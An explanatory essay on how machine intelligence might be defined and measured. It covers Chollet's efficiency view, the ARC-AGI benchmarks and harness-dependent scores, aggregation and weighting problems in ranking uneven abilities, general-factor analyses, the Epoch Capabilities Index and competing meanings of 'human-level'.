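The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it was a mistake to leave humans out of the definition. He also thinks a measure of intelligence shouldn't just reward performance, because developers can raise performance at any known task by writing their own knowledge into a program or training it on an enormous number of examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he mentions OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, ordinary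 players found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at a new task, the one that ends up better at it is more intelligent.

**Prior knowledge** is how much of a solution the system already contains. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but only 300 bits are needed if the program can use what is already in the system. The system then starts with 70 percent of the solution. Knowledge that doesn't help with the task hardly counts.

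**Experience** is the relevant information a system receives while learning that is new to it. Repeating a lesson adds no experience for a learner who has already absorbed it, but each repetition counts as experience for a slow learner who still needs it.

**Generalisation difficulty** is how far a good solution has to go beyond whatever would have worked in training. Suppose a learner is shown −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The simplest rule consistent with both is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if −0.1 is also true, but a learner who kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

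All three rely on the lengths of shortest programs, so Chollet's formula also requires a reference machine and lengths that nobody can compute. This matters less to him than to Legg and Hutter, because he wants a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a similar view. It expresses doubt that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

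Chollet limits his measure to tasks that matter to people. Like Flynn, he compares general intelligence with general athletic ability. But even the fittest person would die on Venus, because human bodies suit only a tiny part of the universe. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but are helpless in four.

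Chollet argues that we can measure intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, because no method is best at everything, and that the human range is the only one we can meaningfully approach at present. He lets the user of the measure decide how much weight each task gets. This choice is as subjective as the choice of a reference machine, but it is easier to see and argue about. A reader can object that a test gives too much weight to chess, but few would notice if chess got that weight because it had a short description on the reference machine.

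Under Chollet's approach, a machine can still count as more intelligent than us if it learns human tasks more efficiently than people do or masters a broader range of them. But the approach provides no way to compare us with something that does nothing we care about.

### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Each puzzle in Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid words and cultural symbols and assume only the basic knowledge that infants seem to have about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

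The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of ready-made operations. By 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 percent. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, so accuracy alone was a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet had defined it.

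Reasoning models then made rapid progress on both versions, possibly helped by training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation that now runs the tests, describes how a developer could generate millions of such puzzles and train a model on them. It also gives some evidence that models had seen ARC material. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own colour code, referring to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although its instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

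ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. The player gets no instructions and must find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. Most of the games are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the 25 public ones.

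The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level it is

*(actions taken by a typical successful person ÷ actions taken by the AI system)²*

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, it gets 1 percent for that level. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among the leading models, with 0.50 percent. This didn't mean that it could complete only one level in 200, because it may have completed more of them very inefficiently.

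Like relabelling the scores of the four AI systems, squaring keeps the order of scores on any one level but changes how large an improvement looks. If a system took ten times as many actions as people on every level and later took only twice as many, its score would rise from 1 to 25 percent with squaring and from 10 to 50 percent without it.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all its games, but a game could be included if only two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level, so a typical person may not be able to solve it. The score also leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to account for, because it doesn't penalize a system for time spent thinking between actions or for experience gained in training. The test relies on the games being new enough that this experience doesn't help much.

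### Did the model score 99.9 percent?

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same private games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. These are the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost of the test |
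|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

In March the foundation had planned to use no harness for official scores, because harnesses can contain human ingenuity. Researchers had built harnesses for three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one. In another game it scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the screen and press the buttons, but it needed a strategy that people had written, which worked only for some games.

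A model can't play without supporting software, known as a harness. In the official tests, a program showed the model each screen, told it to win and carried its replies forward to the next turn. This was still a harness, though the foundation had chosen a very plain one, and somebody had to decide what the model could remember.

In July, OpenAI objected to that decision in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. When OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, the model completed all six levels. Neither setting is specific to one game, and people who take the test also remember their earlier reasoning.

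The adapter makes it harder to compare models from different companies because it is specific to OpenAI, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and the 62.7 percent Astra scored without the adapter, which is still an enormous improvement.

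So the standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is better for judging what OpenAI's whole system can do. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, there is a good case for judging the whole system. Chollet includes memory in his definition, and someone who forgot their reasoning after every move would learn a new game slowly, even if each move was clever. But a harness that contains the winning strategy for a game should not count, since the people who wrote it did most of the learning.

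ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This must refer to the adapter runs, because a system that beat people on nearly every level couldn't score as low as 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and praising how efficiently it learned to deal with new environments. In six months, the best models went from almost no success at these games to learning them in fewer moves than most people.

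This is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind efficiently once it starts playing. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person can, and it says it isn't claiming that this result shows Astra has that ability. The result doesn't show that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warned in June that tests like these might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The foundation also can't see everything a company used to train its model, so it can't rule out that Astra was trained on similar games.

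The foundation expects to keep making new tests as machines match people on the old ones. If designers keep finding games that people learn easily and machines don't, the tests that machines passed will have covered only part of human learning. If designers try hard and can no longer find such games, that will be better evidence of a general ability than any single score.

### Two definitions from 2026

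Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, returns to a definition for any physical system, from a rock to a brain. He calls the quantity *intelligence density*:

*intelligence density = log N ÷ C*

*N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. A rock scores about zero because it responds in much the same way to everything.

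Choi's most interesting comparison is between ways of doing arithmetic:

- A table of single-digit multiplications has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01. Larger tables have even lower densities.
- A single logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits, for a density of 0.25.
- An adding circuit needs more parts for longer numbers, so its density stays roughly constant.
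- A multiplication program works for numbers of any length without getting longer. Its density keeps rising with the length of the numbers, and Choi therefore describes it as *knowing* multiplication.

This captures the difference between a pupil who has memorised the times tables and one who has learned long multiplication. It also applies to Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Choi estimates the machine's density at about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments, because they consider only what it achieves.

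But density differs from the ordinary meaning of intelligence in other ways. A program of a few lines counts as knowing multiplication by this definition, though it will never learn anything else. Chollet thinks a fixed program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it, and he would credit the programmer instead.

Dividing by the length of the description also makes small systems look better. Legg and Hutter had already objected to judging intelligence relative to resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Choi's figures are also relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess. They can distinguish calculating from looking up answers within a domain, but they don't show whether a person who is better at conversation is more intelligent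 than a machine that is better at chess.

In the other proposal, *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) puts more weight on keeping the word's ordinary meaning. He wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two AI systems. He judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the existing use of the word, exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail on similarity because people don't use the word that way.

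After comparing six definitions, Chen concludes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This is closer to how people use the word than Choi's definition is. Someone who foresees a storm and brings in the washing seems more intelligent than someone who foresees it but leaves the washing out. A thermometer doesn't meet Chen's definition because it predicts nothing, and a weather program doesn't meet it because it gets no benefit from predicting the storm.

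Benefit is hard to compare, however. A rich investor can gain more from a correct forecast than a poor investor can, without being any cleverer. It's also unclear what would count as a benefit to a language model that predicts the next word. We could count benefits to its users, but the result would then depend partly on how they used its answers. To put people and machines on one scale, somebody would still have to decide which predictions matter and how much each benefit is worth.

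"Intelligence" may refer to more than one property, as Carnap found "probability" does. People used "probability" both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Carnap concluded that neither concept could replace the other and that no broader concept covered both. Legg and Hutter measure success, Chollet measures learning, and Choi measures how much a system can do for its size. If these are different properties, a better formula for one won't measure the others.

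## Can uneven abilities be ranked on one line?

Even people who agree to judge intelligence by success at tasks must combine many successes and failures into one verdict. This is easy if one system is better at everything, but AI models tend to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale can rank such different patterns of ability without arbitrary choices.

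The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence *familiar* and expect machine intelligence to be *strange*. A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, and even within one subject it may combine deep insight with mistakes few people would make. The terms describe how similar a mind is to ours, not how good it is, so a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's.

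They reject what they call the linear model, which places narrow programs such as Deep Blue below humans, artificial general intelligence at about human level and superintelligence above. They imagine someone who lists every kind of mental task, weights each one, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a score. The formula might even sharply lower the score of a system that is incompetent at anything important. However carefully the formula is designed, they say, someone else could design an equally plausible one that gives a very different result.

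They also object to using humans as the standard. The standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. It also favours whatever our species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell, and humans might score poorly on a standard based on dolphins, which could include communicating by echolocation.

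If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, many forecasts of an intelligence explosion have a problem regardless of the dates they predict. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. They point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if there is no way to put intelligences in order along the second axis.

### When the weights matter

Suppose three systems take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100.

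| System | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 83.5 |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 53.5 |
| Z | 99 | 95 | 10 | 68 | 88.3 |

X beats Y on every ability, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. X also beats Z if the weights are equal, but it loses if the third ability counts for only a tenth of the total. If the first two abilities share the remaining weight equally, Z overtakes X when the third ability's weight falls below one sixth. So "X is more intelligent than Y" can be plainly true, while whether X is more intelligent than Z depends on how much we care about each ability.

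We can sometimes rank systems without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone agrees that each ability should count for at least a fifth of the total, X beats Z under every weighting that meets this condition. Disagreement about weights therefore matters only if reasonable weights give different rankings.

Dominance also doesn't depend on how the tests are scored. Suppose a new marking scheme for the test of the third ability turns scores of 10, 40 and 70 into 30, 35 and 40. Nobody's rank on that test changes, and X still dominates Y. But with equal weights, X now averages 70 and Z averages 74.7. An equally weighted average isn't neutral, because the spacing of the marks also affects how much each test counts.

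But dominance gets rarer as we compare more abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, one of two systems would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only about once in 500 times with ten. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when the comparison includes every environment a computer can simulate. Dominance is useful only if we limit the list of abilities or if the abilities tend to rise together.

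### Combining different kinds of scale

Many ordinary concepts raise the same difficulty. Whether one country is more democratic than another depends on voter turnout, the fairness of elections and the protection of civil liberties, among other things. Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* how anyone can combine such dimensions when they are measured on different kinds of scale. We might measure an AI model's speed in seconds, which is a ratio scale, its knowledge by a test score, which is at best on an interval scale, and its jokes by asking judges to rank them.

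We could convert all three to rankings, but we would lose information about how much faster one model is than another. Or we could turn the joke ranking into numbers, for instance by counting how many rivals each model beats, but then a model's score would rise whenever a model with worse jokes was added to the comparison.

A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that the problem has no good solution. She considers rules that put things in an overall order by their levels on several dimensions, where levels on different kinds of scale can't be compared with one another. It seems reasonable to require that

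- the rule works whatever the levels are, and ranks any two things against each other
- things at the same level on every dimension rank equally
- the order of two things depends only on their own levels
- something better on every dimension is better overall
- very small changes in level don't overturn a clear ranking
- relabelling the scales in any allowed way leaves the ranking unchanged.

Any rule that meets all these requirements ranks by one group of dimensions and ignores the rest. It might rank the AI model by speed alone, for example, without using knowledge or jokes even to break ties. It would be absurd to call knowledge a part of intelligence and then give it no role in deciding who is more intelligent.

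We could avoid the problem by dropping the requirement about small changes and ranking models by knowledge first, using speed only to break ties. But then a model that could recall one more fact would rank above one that was a thousand times faster, and few people would accept that.

Hedden and Nebel question the last requirement instead. If all the numbers for length in a table double, the objects may really be twice as long, or the units may have changed from inches to half-inches. A ranking shouldn't change when only the units change, but it may well change when the objects do. Khmelnitskaya's framework uses only the numbers, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Hedden and Nebel propose a framework that ranks things by their actual quantities, such as length and speed. They think that in this framework the requirement no longer looks harmless and the theorem doesn't rule out overall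 comparisons.

This is a good defence of the idea that uneven abilities can be ranked, but it doesn't produce a ranking. Hedden and Nebel say they aren't proposing any particular method and suspect that no single one suits every concept. They're sympathetic to the orthodox view that overall comparisons always have an answer. If that view is right, there is a fact about whether X is more intelligent than Z, but nobody has shown how to find it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would deny that there is such a fact.

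### In defence of a rough ranking

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, parodies arguments against superhuman AI by giving seven "proofs" that no machine can be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any future machine will surely be larger than us by some measures and smaller by others. The paper concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

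A cargo ship is obviously larger than a person even though largeness has no official definition, so the parody shows that a comparison can be meaningful without a single measure. But the ship dominates a person because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is to comparisons without dominance. Even size becomes ambiguous when we ask *how much* larger something is. A statue twice as tall as a person, with the same proportions, has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. The parody is a good answer to the claim that machines could never be more intelligent than us because intelligence has many parts, but it doesn't support the claim that they will be a billion times more intelligent.

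The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more careful defence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. There may be no objective ranking of Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. "Strength" is still a useful word because people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. If they didn't, Alexander says, it would be fair to abandon the word.

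He thinks "intelligence" passes the same test. Scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands. GPT-4 also scored higher than GPT-3 on both halves.

This makes "intelligence" a useful word for comparing people with people, or models with models. But abilities can be correlated within each of two groups without being correlated across them. Suppose three people and three models take a science test and a puzzle test.

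| Test-taker | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 80 |
| Person 2 | 20 | 85 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 |

Among the people, whoever is better at science is also better at puzzles, and the same is true of the models. But across all six, the correlation between science and puzzle scores is about −0.86. By Alexander's own test, intelligence would not be a useful concept for the combined group. The numbers are invented, but many language models have done better than most people on graduate-level science questions and worse on simple visual puzzles. How well the concept works for people and machines together therefore depends on how uneven the machines' abilities are at the time.

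In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't one either, "and yet humans are able to blow chimpanzees out of the water." They think a similar gap could open between machines and us.

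People aren't better than chimpanzees at everything. A commenter under *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* notes that a chimpanzee is probably better than any athlete at planning a route through the treetops. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a blog post that uses the supersized-machines parody to make a similar argument, admits that chimpanzees may be smarter in a few specific ways, but replies that people can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon, and that chimpanzees survive because we let them.

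This is a strong answer if the question is who would control the world. Some abilities matter much more than others for that, so they can be weighted by how much they help. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore do without a general scale of intelligence, but they need evidence that machines could get much better than us at whatever gives humans power over chimpanzees, such as science, planning and persuasion. Their comparison shows that large gaps in such abilities can exist between uneven minds, but it doesn't show that machines will get that far ahead of people.

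The unevenness may also be temporary. In the post about intelligence graphs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a text of exactly 269 words and produced 401. According to the post, no human could write code in several languages and fail at this. But a commenter tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, and it succeeded. Another commenter expected machines to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would describe the change well enough.

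*Does It Matter* proposes defining artificial general intelligence as the point when nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than humans. This definition again relies on dominance, so it doesn't require weighting the abilities. It's also very demanding, because a single stubborn weakness would keep AI from meeting it. A commenter on the post predicts that even very skilled systems will still do some things that look incredibly dumb to us, though they may learn to avoid those situations, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room.

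### One factor across many models

If models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, one number can summarise them fairly well, as the general factor *g* does for people. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on standard benchmarks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. An earlier study of 29 models and 27 tasks, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found that three factors described the results better than one did. These were reasoning, comprehension and basic skill at modelling language.

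So the scores do tend to rise together, at least across these models. A general ability might be the cause, but the correlation doesn't prove it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) recall an old criticism of research on *g*. Factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain a pattern of scores, but it can't exclude other explanations.

One such explanation is model size. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites Ilić and Gignac's study and another that closely links many of the models' capabilities to training compute. Larger models usually train on more text about everything, so they may get better at history and algebra for unrelated reasons. Similarly, children's vocabulary and shoe size both increase between the ages of four and sixteen, but no general ability produces both.

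A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model's score on each of ten tests is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on how much compute went into training and has a variance of 4. The other is separate for each test, unrelated to everything else, and has a variance of 1. The correlation between any two tests is then

*4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8*

and the share of the variation that a single dimension explains is

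*(1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 82 percent.*

This is close to what Ruan and colleagues found, although the imaginary models have no general ability apart from the effects of compute. If we compare only models of similar size, so that the variance due to compute falls from 4 to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2 and a single dimension explains only 28 percent of the variance in scores. A sample that ranges from tiny models to enormous ones will therefore seem to have a much stronger general factor than a sample of the year's best models.

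Many of the models in such samples are also variants of one another, and developers train them on similar text with similar methods. The factor may therefore partly reflect how companies build models, and it could weaken if those companies began to specialise.

The factor can still be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest treating *g* as shorthand for the correlations, without claiming that it causes anything. A buyer could then reasonably use a model's overall score to guess how it will do on an untried task, though the guess may be poor. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on the ARC puzzles with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models that did better at the puzzles weren't necessarily the ones people preferred.

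Dhar and colleagues propose measuring *generality* instead of intelligence, starting with average performance over a range of tasks. They note that of two systems with the same average, one may fail on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also look at how a system's success is spread across levels of difficulty, and count a smaller spread as greater generality.

This doesn't avoid the problem of weights, because somebody has to decide how often each task occurs in the range. The formula for spread can also rate a system as less general after it learns to solve harder problems, which a measure of generality shouldn't do. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, the formula makes the weaker system about 32 times as general because its successes fall in a narrower band.

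### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the most careful attempt to rank AI models on one line. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using the method of Ho and colleagues. No model has been tested on all 41, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the method has to link the benchmarks to compare models from different years.

It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

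*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. A program adjusts every *C*, *D* and *s* until the curves fit the known scores as closely as possible.

Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, and a newer model scores 88 percent. By the formula, the newer model is 10 points more capable. Suppose the newer model then scores 50 percent on a harder benchmark with the same slope, and the latest model scores 88 percent. The latest model is another 10 points ahead, which puts it 20 points above the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

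The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A 10-point rise is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's score can change slightly even when it has no new results, because each new set of results changes the whole fit.

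By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index, like IQ, has no true zero, so this doesn't mean Astra is a third more capable. But gaps between scores can be compared, and the gap between GPT-4 and Astra is about twice the gap between the two reference models. If 5 points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 41 points would make it about 300 times as long, raising it from GPT-4's three and a half minutes to about 18 hours. Nobody has confirmed that the relation holds so far up the scale.

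Epoch's method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models more clearly, so nobody had to decide whether mathematics matters more than coding. This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who assumed that somebody would have to pick the weights. But Epoch does choose the benchmarks, preferring those that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If it added twenty more coding tests, the general capability score would measure something closer to coding ability. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent at its speciality, and developers can raise a model's score by training it for popular benchmarks.

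A single index is also hard to extend to people. If most people do better on a set of visual puzzles than on a set of science questions, and most models do the reverse, no single difficulty rating for each set can be right for both groups. The index works for language models partly because they have a lot in common.

### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities instead. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on a century of research on how people's test scores vary together. They test AI models in ten areas based on the theory, each worth 10 percent of the total score. A score of 100 percent means that the system has general intelligence.

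| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On these figures, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas and better in seven, so it would rank higher under any weights that gave those seven areas some importance. But how far a machine is from human-level intelligence does depend on the weights. GPT-5's total of 57 percent would fall to 44 percent if storing long-term memories counted for 30 percent and the other areas shared the rest equally. It would rise to 63 percent if that ability didn't count at all.

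Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90 percent overall and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) also points out that a system with 90 percent for speed earns nine points even if it scores nothing for storing memories, and he asks whether such a system can be called generally intelligent.

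Adding the scores causes difficulty, as does weighting them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness. That doesn't fit Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. One alternative is to multiply the scores and take the root that matches their number, such as the tenth root for ten scores. A single zero would then make the total zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5, which each have a zero, would tie at the bottom. For the three systems X, Y and Z, this method gives 79.6, 49.3 and 45.5. Y now ranks above Z, although Z had a much higher ordinary average. X still ranks above Y because it dominates Y, and multiplying preserves that order.

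The ten areas have one advantage over a list that a developer might draw up, which is that psychologists settled on the structure before anyone used it to judge AI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a system therefore can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. But the theory describes which abilities go together *in people*. Someone who can recall a story a week later can normally recall a list of words too. A machine might do only one of these, or do both some other way, such as by searching its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "contortions" that hide a weakness. They may be right if the aim is to judge whether a machine has a humanlike mind, but whether the memory is in the model or in a file matters less when judging whether the machine can do a job.

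The score also stops at the human level, so it measures how much of the human range a machine covers but not how far the machine exceeds it. A model that far surpasses an educated adult at mathematics gets the same full marks as one that only matches that adult, and a model gets nothing extra for knowing fifty languages. Two systems could therefore both score 100 percent even if one was far more capable.

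### "General" and "human-level"

When LeCun and Hassabis argued in December 2025 over whether humans have general intelligence, they were also arguing over whether there is anything to rank. LeCun's view that people are specialists who overlook their own limits is close to that of Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who say that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. On their view, we can ask only how broad an intelligence is over the goals and environments that interest us. Hassabis's condition for general intelligence is being able in principle to learn anything computable. This separates general learners from chess programs, but we can't use it to rank general learners because they all meet it equally. To rank them, we would have to compare how much time, memory and data each needs, and the result could differ from one subject to another.

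"Human-level" is even less definite, because people use it for very different achievements. These are some of the standards that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues and Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, although not all of them use the phrase itself:

| Who proposed it | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI, in its charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work |
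| Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher | Perform the jobs that people ordinarily do |
| Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple | Go into an average American home and make coffee |
| Susan Schneider, a philosopher, describing the usual view | Be indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks |

A machine could meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a program that ran a bank might be unable to find the coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choosing between standards means deciding what is valuable, and that researchers often present this as a technical matter. OpenAI's definition, for example, leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a relative. They're right that the choice depends on values, but whether a machine meets the chosen standard is a question of fact.

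Whether a machine matches people at "most" tasks depends on how we divide the tasks. Suppose it matches people at six of ten. If we split each of the four tasks it fails into three smaller ones, and it fails all of those too, it now matches people at six of eighteen. It no longer matches people at most tasks, although its abilities haven't changed.

Schneider thinks it's also a mistake to expect machines to become humanlike before they surpass us. A chatbot that already knows far more than any person would have to get worse at some things to be indistinguishable from a normal human. If there is a single scale, a machine that rises from below us to above us must match us overall at some point, just as a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Without an agreed scale, there may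 never be a day when machines reach human level, even if they eventually do almost everything better than people.

In 2026 a comment in *Nature* argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence, because general intelligence doesn't require being good at everything, and no individual person is. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 little more than halfway to that level. New models explain only part of this disagreement. If a machine needs as much breadth as a typical person but may have different gaps, its failure to store memories might be acceptable, as a brilliant chemist's ignorance of music is. If it has to match an educated adult in every area, the same failure disqualifies it. The two gaps also differ, because the chemist could take up the piano and remember the lessons, while a system that can't store what it learns would have to start again each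 time.

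## What can the claim that intelligence is increasing refer to?

People who argue about whether machines have reached human level mostly agree that machines are becoming more intelligent. But they may be referring to different changes, each of which has to be measured separately.

| What is increasing | What one would measure | Kind of scale |
|---|---|---|
| A system does tasks that no earlier system could do | Success or failure at each task | Order only, and only if it can still do the old tasks |
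| A system does more kinds of task | How many kinds it can do, from an agreed list | Ratio, but the count depends on how the list divides them |
| A system learns from less | Examples or attempts needed to reach a set standard | Ratio |
| A system works faster | Time taken for the same work | Ratio |
| A system works more cheaply | Price of a completed task of a set quality | Ratio |
| A system runs in more copies | Number of copies at work | Ratio |
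| A system ranks higher against people | Share of people it outperforms | Order only, as a measure of ability |
| People and machines together achieve more | Output, such as theorems proved or patients cured | Ratio for each kind of output, but no natural total |

Most of these changes can be stated as multiples, such as working twice as fast or learning a game in half as many moves. But these numbers don't combine into an amount of intelligence, because nobody knows how much speed is worth a given amount of breadth. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index mostly record new and more varied abilities, while Kurzweil's billionfold increase was mostly about speed and copies.

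These changes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company releases a smaller version of its best model that answers in a third of the time and needs a fifth of the computing power. The company can run five times as many copies on the same chips and charge less for each answer. But the smaller model fails some tasks that the larger one can do, and it can't do any new ones.
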